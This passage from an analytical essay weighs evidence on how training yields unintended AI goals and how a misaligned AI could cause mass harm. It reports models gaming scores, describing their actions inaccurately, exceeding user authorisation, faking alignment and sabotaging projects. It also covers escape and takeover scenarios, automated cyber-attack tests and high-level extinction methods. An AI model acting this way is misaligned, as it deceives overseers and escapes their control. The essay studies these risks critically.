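The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the well-known 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger set of questions and a comparison model trained on secure code. But of the 12 open models they tested, only two showed the effect consistently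 when the training was repeated with a different random seed.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. This model also became more broadly misaligned as training went on. The grader's score carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that training had drawn on something the model had already learned.

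Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character is more likely to give such advice. The model then takes on the character's other traits as well.

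*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this view some support, since models that began better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, which erosion alone can't easily explain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause still contested, partly because the explanations rest on different models and data.

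The four tests can be applied to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is a common method, but a company would not deliberately fill its data with insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. They name three ways something similar could happen in practice: careless data collection, deliberate poisoning by an attacker, and tasks so difficult that developers can't tell when they are rewarding a wrong answer.

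The evidence for a goal is the weakest part of the account. In most of these experiments, researchers ask a model questions and grade its answers. A model that describes what it would do as ruler of the world shows something about the character it is imitating, but it hasn't steered towards any outcome. It is also hard to call malicious behavior "reliable" when it appears in only 6% of answers.

The effect reaches across situations, though unevenly. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets, and left out any question from the same field as the training data. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, and part of the higher figure may reflect lost ability. Models with the same score on the original eight questions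 often misbehaved in different ways, so fine-tuning is unlikely to give them all the same hostile goal.

Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models. The two results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

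### What reduced the effect

Emergent misalignment proved surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, and the researchers attributed even those to a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the advice was unrelated to the original bad code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours became less frequent but stayed above their original level.

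Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, stopping training early prevented it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they made each training adjustment much smaller, which reduced misalignment by 76.5%.

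Stopping training early helped much less when the task was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on Schreiber and Goldstein's main test, and none could learn 90% of the task without doing so. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also gives reason for caution. It reports experiments that varied the training schedule, in which no strong run learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

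A repaired model may also still misbehave in some circumstances. Schreiber and Goldstein discuss inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its normal character. This cut emergent misalignment in a smaller OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. Domingues and colleagues cite similar cases in which models passed the standard evaluations and then misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data or contained some other trigger. Anyone who claims to have corrected a model therefore needs to test it in situations beyond those used for the repair.

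### Misalignment that followed from reward hacking

A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues began with much more ordinary training. The researchers told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

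It also began to do things nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, reasoned about harmful goals, and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, it tried to sabotage the work. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Each of three changes reduced the problem: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last change, the model still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. In the educational version of the insecure code experiment, a harmless reason for writing insecure code also prevented broad misalignment. In both experiments, the wider effect of training on a behaviour depended on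 the reason the model was given for it.

OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no misalignment on their main test, but the model did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature associated with toxic characters also became more active. Training a model to cheat on code therefore doesn't always make it broadly malicious, and a score of zero on one test doesn't rule out wider effects.

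The Anthropic study is stronger evidence than the insecure-code experiment in two respects. The tasks came from real training, and an agent that sabotages a project is taking actions, which brings it closer to having a goal. But the researchers chose environments where cheating was possible and told the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens by accident. It also doesn't identify one outcome that the model pursued throughout. The evidence on correction is mixed, since the first repair worked only in conversations and later ones did better.

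### Can AI systems do the repairs?

If correction needs more tests and more varied training, AI systems might supply both. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and trying training methods and reading one another's results. A separate program scored each attempt and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

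For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' repairs with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, which covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans submitted one idea without seeing any results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

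In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That result counts against any account in which unintended behaviour, once learned, is nearly impossible to remove.

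But each of the ten problems already had good tests, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. An agent can't improve a score for a problem that nobody has learned to measure. Training also can't distinguish a model that has lost a bad goal from one that merely behaves well in every available test. The unseen test and the audits reduce this worry without removing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems would notice, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

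There is also some evidence of specification gaming by the agents themselves. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score through random variation. Other agents disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the tests. Nobody had trained the agents to do this for the experiment. Still, these were isolated tactics for raising a score, and they don't show that the agents had any goal beyond the task.

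### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

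The same article suggests a possible cause. The new model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles. If training rewarded finished tasks more reliably than it penalised broken limits, this would be a textbook case of specification gaming. But OpenAI hasn't established that this happened. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company still planned to look for the root cause.

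This case passes the first test more clearly than any of the experiments, because a leading company was training a product and didn't want the behaviour. It is harder to judge on the other tests. The press reports don't give failure rates or describe how the model was tested, so an outsider can't tell whether it steered towards finishing tasks by any means or had several separate bad habits. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The results will be useful evidence on correction if the company publishes them. For now, the decision shows that training at a leading company can still produce unwanted behaviour, and that testing can catch at least some of it before release.

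### The analogy with evolution

Long before these experiments, people used human evolution to argue that unintended goals were likely. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. An AI might likewise end up with goals that differ from what training selected for. Langosco and colleagues repeat the comparison and explain the mismatch by saying that, in a complicated world, a goal like eating rich food is easier to learn than genetic fitness, and that the two went together for most of human history.

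But evolution differs from AI training in important ways. Evolution selects genes, which build a brain that then learns from experience, while gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's behaviour. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that training is better compared to learning during a person's lifetime, when the brain's reward system shapes what the person comes to value. Evolution also couldn't test people in a world with contraception and then revise them, whereas developers can invent new situations to test a model in and then retrain it. And a language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty and human welfare before anyone starts to reward it for them, but our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

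These differences make the analogy a poor basis for estimating how likely misaligned goals are, but they don't undermine the more modest point that selecting a system for one outcome can leave it pursuing another. The CoinRun experiments showed this for gradient descent itself, so the point no longer depends on the analogy with evolution.

### Counting the possible goals

Another old argument is that a great many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, but only a few of them are what its developers want. If training picks one of the many goals that produce good behavior, it will probably pick a wrong one.

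Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly object that the same argument would show that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network learns to answer yes-or-no questions, and 20 questions never appear in its training. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer those 20 questions, and every one fits the training data perfectly. If they were all equally likely, the network would on average get half of the new questions right. Real networks often do much better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

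Defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant every goal to be equally likely, and that a goal's likelihood depends on how easily training finds it. Suppose 500 unintended goals fit the training data, and training is 1,000 times as likely to find the intended goal as any particular one of the others. The chance of an unintended goal is then 500 in 1,500, or one in three. If training is only 10 times as likely to find the intended goal, the chance rises to 500 in 510, or 98%. The number of unintended goals is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how strongly training favours the intended one.

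Nobody has measured which goals training favours in an advanced AI. In CoinRun, training favoured the wrong goal because running right is simpler than finding a coin. But "be helpful" may also be fairly simple for a model that has learned from human writing. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that counting possible goals proves very little on its own, but their objection doesn't show that training will produce the intended goal.

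### Do designed systems lack drives?

LeCun and Zador claim that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved, and they are partly right. A network inherits no fear of death, so anyone who predicts that it will have one should be able to say which data or rewards would produce it.

But the claim assumes that engineers design an AI's goals, when they design only the training process. The models in the emergent misalignment experiments had no evolutionary history, yet they produced threats and talk of domination. Wang and colleagues' work suggests that some of this comes from human writing, which is full of characters with strong drives. A model trained to predict that writing learns to imitate them. An imitated drive may be weaker or less stable than a real one, which is a good reason to apply the tests for lasting goals rather than assume that a model has none.

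### Amodei's more moderate account

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these camps in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects both the idea that AI systems will simply do what people ask and the claim that training will inevitably make them seek power. He thinks the latter claim relies too much on abstract reasoning about a single, coherent goal.

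Amodei expects models to be more complicated and much stranger than that. They pick up many possible personalities from human writing, and later training selects among them in ways that developers don't fully control. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a terrible extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. He worries that a model's character could go wrong in many ways, some of which could be dangerous in a very capable system, though he doesn't claim that any one of these examples is likely.

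This account starts from how companies train models today, and it fits the evidence about imitated characters better than the picture of an AI with one fixed purpose does. It is less convincing about whether the resulting goals would last. A strange character that appears in some conversations and disappears after 120 corrective examples is very different from a goal that shapes an AI's behaviour for years. Pessimists could answer that companies increasingly train AI agents on long tasks, which reward persistence and might give such a character steadier goals. That is a reasonable prediction, but none of these experiments followed a model long enough to confirm it.

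### What remains open

Even an account that passed all four tests would not show whether the goal extends beyond the current task. The CoinRun agent moved right in level after level, but its training never rewarded it for anything that happened after a level ended. An AI could just as reliably pursue success on its current task and be indifferent to what happens next week. To find out, researchers would have to give the AI choices in which it could give up some success now for more success later, or for more success on tasks that other copies of it were doing.

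The account would also leave entirely open how a misaligned AI causes catastrophe. It wouldn't establish whether the goal gives the AI a reason to harm anyone, or whether the AI could succeed against people who resist.

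## Judging an account of how a misaligned AI causes mass harm

Suppose training has left the grid system with a lasting goal of clear screens, and the system would gain by locking the engineers out. It still has to keep them out. To judge this part of the story, grant the hostile aim completely and look only at the means. Four questions help:

1. Which outcome does the account claim: mass death, disempowerment or extinction?
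2. Which capabilities and physical resources would the AI need?
3. Who would resist, and with what?
4. Which steps has somebody measured, and which does the account assume?

In the grid story, very many people die in one country during one winter. The AI needs control of the switching equipment, convincing false reports, and backup computers that keep running. Engineers, police and an army oppose it, and they can drive to substations, cut cables and bring in generators. The story assumes that they fail. Anyone defending it would have to explain why crews with diesel generators couldn't keep the hospitals and water pumps going.

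A sceptic who says people would just pull the plug has to answer the same questions. The sceptic is assuming that somebody would notice the attack in time, know which machines to switch off and have the authority to do it, and that people could manage without whatever else those machines were running.

The outcome comes first because "catastrophe" can mean very different outcomes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and goes straight on to a public statement about the risk of extinction. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among the research organisation's experts, Benjamin Boudreaux worried about "a slow-moving catastrophe" that gradually weakens people's institutions and their control over their lives. He said it wouldn't require superintelligence. His colleague Jonathan Welburn feared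 that the owners of AI would end up with all the wealth and decision-making, but he expected this to be temporary, even if the harm lasted for generations. An AI could contribute to either of these outcomes without being able to overpower anyone.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, is the best-known argument that deals only with how AI could cause catastrophe. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. By defeat he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his claim covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

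Earlier accounts, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, usually involved an AI vastly more intelligent than any person. It would improve itself, break into computers all over the world, manipulate people and invent new weapons. Karnofsky thinks many readers will find this convincing, but argues that the AI doesn't have to be that intelligent. A system that could only do what a skilled person can do from a computer might win because there would be so many copies of it.

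His estimate depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Adapting a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing that went into training would then be enough to run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

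That equals 300 million copies working for a year each, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and at least 5% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

The figure is the computing used for training divided by the computing needed to run a copy, and both numbers are very uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, and training took no more, there would be 30 million copies. He points out that the report's central assumptions, which change both numbers, would give more copies than his own do. Thirty million skilled workers who never sleep would still be a formidable opponent, so his argument holds even if the figure is ten times too high.

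A bigger difficulty is that these workers would run on servers that people own, power and can reach. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for them, but suggests that they would behave well at first, as rebels do before a revolution, while they looked for somewhere safe to run. They might use money, threats or deception to get people to rent servers and buildings for them, or secretly use a company's data centre for their own work while it appeared to be doing the company's. From such a headquarters they could build robots, develop weapons and break into other people's equipment. Even if people had deliberately kept human-level AI scarce, a single escaped copy could find plenty of computing power to rent or steal.

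The post is clear about the outcome and the capabilities, but much less clear about the resistance the AIs would face. It describes several ways they could get a headquarters, and says that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". It doesn't work through how any of these plans would fare against a government that had discovered it. Karnofsky responds to the objection that warning signs would let people stop the AIs early by pointing out that civil wars also have warning signs and still break out quickly. That is true, but governments have also put down many rebellions.

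The argument also depends on the AIs being on the same side. Karnofsky says that having many companies and governments with their own AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs were willing to coordinate. But he assumes that willingness from the start, and it is a large assumption. If half of the copies stayed loyal to their users, people would have 150 million skilled allies, and the numbers would no longer clearly favour the attackers. Whether the copies would all share a goal depends on how training produced it, so judging this part of the argument also requires an account of how misaligned goals arise.

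### Whether ability alone is a reason to worry

Karnofsky thinks that anyone who accepts his argument "should already be worried about misaligned AI", even before hearing how an AI might form its own goals. He adds in a footnote that this assumes readers accept other points from his earlier series of posts, such as that AI able to do most of what people do to advance science and technology could be developed this century. He says very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so when considering whether a new one is dangerous, the sensible question is "Why wouldn't it be?"

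*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose we learned that superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or destroy humanity were on their way to Earth, and that every theory about what they wanted was flawed. They might come in peace, but few people would feel comfortable about their arrival.

Both arguments give a good reason for caution, but neither helps much in estimating how likely an attack is. Airline passengers fly with pilots who could crash the plane. They accept this because they know a lot about what pilots want, airlines screen pilots, and there is usually a second pilot in the cockpit. Pilots' ability to kill everyone on board is the reason for those checks, but it isn't evidence that they are likely to do so.

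The aliens are alarming because the example rules out any knowledge of their goals. Developers know more about an AI because they train and test it, although the experiments on emergent misalignment show how incomplete such tests can be. How much people should worry about a very capable AI therefore depends partly on how good this knowledge is, which Karnofsky's argument about means can't settle. But the argument does justify a higher standard of proof. A company that wants to run 300 million copies of a human-level system should need much better evidence about its goals than a company that wants to run a chess program.

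The ability to defeat humanity also isn't a reason to worry about *misaligned* AI in particular. If 300 million copies could defeat humanity for reasons of their own, they could presumably do it on the orders of whoever controlled them.

### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

Karnofsky argues in general terms, whereas a team at RAND tried to work out specific attacks. Their study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025, and The Sociable covered it in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains how he worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only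 the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try.

They considered three methods, starting with nuclear war. The team judged that an AI that somehow fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

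Disease was more worrying. Vermeer believes a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population, and a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. It would have to kill 99.9999% to leave about 8,000. The team still concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, and that an AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to find and kill them too.

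The last method was to make the planet too hot. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it.

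Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for AI to kill everyone. His own cases are less reassuring. He calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, and industry could make the quantity of gases described in his calculation. In both cases the hard part is carrying out the plan, which includes keeping it secret, controlling the factories and reaching the last survivors. That difficulty depends on how capable the AI is, so an estimate based on what people could manage may overstate it for a much more capable system.

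The study does bring out a point that explanations of AI risk often miss, which is that the attacker's advantage in biology is partly reversed when the goal is extinction. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* repeats the common argument for that advantage, that a defender has to guard against many possible attacks and an attacker needs only one that works. But to cause extinction, the attacker has to reach every community on Earth, while humanity survives if one large enough group does.

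Vermeer's team also listed four things that the AI would need:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it, since killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed

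The first of the four requirements is a goal, although Vermeer introduces them all as capabilities. The team didn't study how an AI might get such a goal. Vermeer says only that someone might create an AI that met all four requirements, "perhaps even unintentionally". So the study isn't evidence either way on how misaligned goals arise.

It is also doubtful that extinction would always require someone or something that aims to cause it. Missiles and germs do seem to require this, because somebody has to keep using them until nobody is left. It is less obvious for an AI whose goal is to build ever more power stations and which ignores what happens to the farmland underneath them. The grid system didn't have the goal of killing anyone either, but people died because it neglected the faults.

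### Losing control without dying

The RAND team considered only extinction, so its findings don't rule out disempowerment. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, makes this its main criticism. Conquerors rarely kill everybody in the territory they want. When German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. The Observatory calculates that loss of control required killing only about 0.01% of the population.

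RAND's four requirements look quite different if the AI only has to take control. It doesn't need the objective of causing extinction, and it may not need to manage without people, because people who have surrendered can keep running the power stations. Persuasion becomes more important. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire them. RAND also thinks a biological attack would depend on capable robots being common, but the Observatory similarly objects that an AI could pay or deceive people into doing the work.

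However, the Dutch example is weak evidence. The Dutch army had already been fighting a much stronger invader for several days when the bombers came, so the 1,150 deaths alone didn't cause the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, largely because other countries were still fighting Germany. Disempowerment has to last, so an AI would have to hold on to power against everyone who hadn't surrendered, and against later rebellions by those who had. Even if an AI needed to kill fewer people than RAND considered, holding on to power could still be extremely hard.

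In the comments, a reader complained that the reply had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. The reply's defender answered that losing control makes extinction easier, since an AI that ruled the world could take its time and order one group to kill another, or have people build weapons under some pretext. This is plausible if the AI had lasting control, but the Observatory supports the claim that it would only with historical analogies. The Observatory is still right that RAND's result doesn't prove AI can't take over, though the reader correctly described what RAND had set out to study.

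### What researchers have measured

According to Axios, people could lose control of AI only if it got much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers have measured some of these abilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack computer networks. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the exercise, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished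 in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, in three of ten attempts. That exercise involves the kind of computers that control industrial equipment, so it is closer to the grid story.

These results show that an AI can carry out a long attack without a person guiding each step. They date from spring 2026, so they are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now than as a limit. But in both exercises the attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. In the grid story, the hard part begins when the engineers notice the attack, and these exercises stop before that point.

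The researchers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Its success is evidence about the means an AI could use to cause harm, and that evidence would be just as strong if the model had no unintended goals.

AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models did better than that trend predicted. AISI warns that the trend doesn't show when AI will reach a particular level or how well it will do against real defences. The trend is a good reason not to base a sceptical argument on what AI couldn't do last year, but it doesn't by itself show that an AI able to break into a company's network could take control of a country's army.

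The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe two studies from 2024 in which people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. Later reports by AI companies suggested that newer models were more useful. Both kinds of evidence leave out much of what an attack requires, including laboratory skill and equipment that most would-be attackers don't have. Both also concern help given to people, whereas an AI acting for itself would need robots or people it had persuaded to do the physical work.

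Business Today reports that an MIT Technology Review contributor thinks present-day AI has no realistic way to kill everyone. The measurements are consistent with this view. But most people who fear extinction are talking about more capable systems, and the most important steps by which those systems would cause it are still assumptions. For example, nobody has tested whether an AI could keep a headquarters running for a year while a government looked for it.

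### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who are asked how exactly an AI would win sometimes answer that they don't need to know. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can confidently predict the result without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could predict the moves would be just as good. In the same way, they argue, we can expect a much more intelligent AI to defeat us even if we can't say how.

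The Existential Risk Observatory uses a similar argument against RAND. It says the RAND team tried to predict what something vastly smarter than its members would do. The Observatory sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, germs and gases.

The inference works in chess because there is a great deal of evidence about how skill affects results. Chess ratings even put a number on it. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

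E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula needs no information about the moves, but it does need ratings, which come from the results of earlier games under the same rules. There have been no earlier wars between people and superintelligent machines from which anyone could calculate a rating.

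Chess also gives both players the same pieces. A grandmaster who started without a queen and both rooks would be in serious trouble against a decent club player. In some games, skill beyond a fairly low level makes no difference. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly can always draw, however clever the opponent is.

To use the argument, someone has to show that a conflict with AI would be more like chess than like noughts and crosses, and that the AI wouldn't start at too great a disadvantage. Karnofsky uses his estimate of 300 million copies to argue for the second point. RAND's work supports the other side by pointing to limits that intelligence can't remove, such as the number of warheads in the world. As one reader told the Observatory, even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools. But people listing those tools may miss some, so this is a much stronger objection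 to any particular method than to the claim that some method exists.

The argument is therefore most useful as a warning to sceptics that refuting five plans for taking over the world doesn't show that a sixth wouldn't work. It is much less useful as positive evidence, because it assumes the advantage that people who ask for the mechanism usually want demonstrated.

The chess comparison has no bearing on how misaligned goals arise, because it assumes an opponent and gives no evidence that training would produce one. A beginner expects to lose to a grandmaster because the grandmaster is trying to win. If the grandmaster had come to teach, the difference in skill would help the beginner.

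### Mass killing without a misaligned AI

AI could also help to cause mass harm when its goals are exactly what somebody wanted. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is written for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?" It groups possible events that kill all or almost all humans according to who intended the killing, and includes a story for each. The judgments in the last column below are not from the paper.

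| Who intends to kill | How almost everyone dies | Does the story need a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy and politics; solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Unclear |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each border violation with a larger attack, until the war is global | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip | No |
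| Individuals | Terrorists use a simulated world to rehearse an attack with their AI systems | No |
| AI itself | A social media AI obtains a more general AI, wins a world war with human allies and later replaces people with machines | Yes |

In three of the five stories, the intent comes from people, and the machines do what their owners ask. The first story is harder to classify. Voters, courts and companies cause most of what happens, but towards the end the machines kill violent protesters, which suggests that the machines' goals had drifted from anything their makers wanted.

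The last story is the only one that clearly connects an unintended goal to a catastrophe, and very little of it is about the goal. The AI has learned from imitating people to want to survive, and the rest of the story describes how it pursues that goal. It bribes and frightens an employee into copying another company's AI, and a sizeable minority of humanity accepts the two systems as its government. Later the machines build an economy that doesn't need people. The story includes control of robots, help from people and the ability to carry on alone, which are all on RAND's list. But Critch and Tsimerman simply state that these things happen. They present the story as a possibility that people can avoid, and they don't estimate its likelihood.

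The categories sort scenarios by intent to kill rather than by cause, and a scenario that fits several categories goes in the first one. Suppose a misaligned AI tricked two nuclear powers into attacking each other. The governments would intend to kill, so the event would count as killing by states, even though the AI's goal had started it. Readers therefore can't measure the danger from misalignment by counting the scenarios in the last row.

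Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that misuse and misalignment have much in common because, if an AI could take over the world for itself, a group that controlled it could use it to do the same. The Existential Risk Observatory praises RAND for studying what AI could do instead of whether it would be aligned, because a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous either through its own goals or through the people who used it. This argument is a sounder version of Karnofsky's claim that ability alone should worry us, because it doesn't imply that the worry must be about misalignment.

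Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that large-scale misuse, unlike catastrophe from misalignment, generally depends on an AI that is at least partly aligned with the person misusing it. A dictator who wants to use an AI to seize power, for example, needs it to follow orders reliably over a long plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suspect that some methods for making AI more obedient increase the risk of misuse, because a model trained to be helpful and honest is also more useful to a terrorist. But they don't think reducing misalignment has to make misuse more likely. An AI that gave weight to everybody's interests, for instance, could refuse to help one group dominate the rest.

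A case of misuse is limited evidence about how a misaligned AI could cause mass harm. If a criminal gang used an AI to black out a city, the attack would be strong evidence that an AI can get through a grid's defences, and a misaligned AI could use the same weaknesses. But the gang would also have supplied money, premises, a reason for the AI to be on the network and people who could drive to a substation. An AI acting alone would have to get all of these for itself, so the attack would show less about what it could do without them. The attack also wouldn't show that training had given the AI an unintended goal, because the AI would have been doing what its users told it to.

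## Checking that the goals training produces would lead to that harm

A sound account of training and a sound account of catastrophe may not combine into one argument, because they may describe different AIs. For example, the CoinRun experiment is good evidence that training can produce an unintended goal, and Karnofsky makes a serious case that 300 million human-level AIs could defeat humanity. But 300 million copies of the CoinRun agent wouldn't threaten humanity, because all the agent does is run to the right in a video game.

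This is why Shah wanted the development model and the risk model to use the same notion of AGI. In his slides, he defines AGI only as a powerful AI system and deliberately leaves the level of power vague, so a speaker can easily mean a chatbot in one half of the argument and a superintelligence in the other. A reader can check for this by asking whether an AI with the exact goal that the account of training explains would do what the account of catastrophe describes.

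### What the goal has to be like

If the harm is to come through power-seeking, the goal needs several properties:

1. It covers enough of the world for power to be useful. A system that steers towards a clear screen in one substation gains little from controlling the national network.
2. It reaches far enough into the future for the AI to gain power and then use it.
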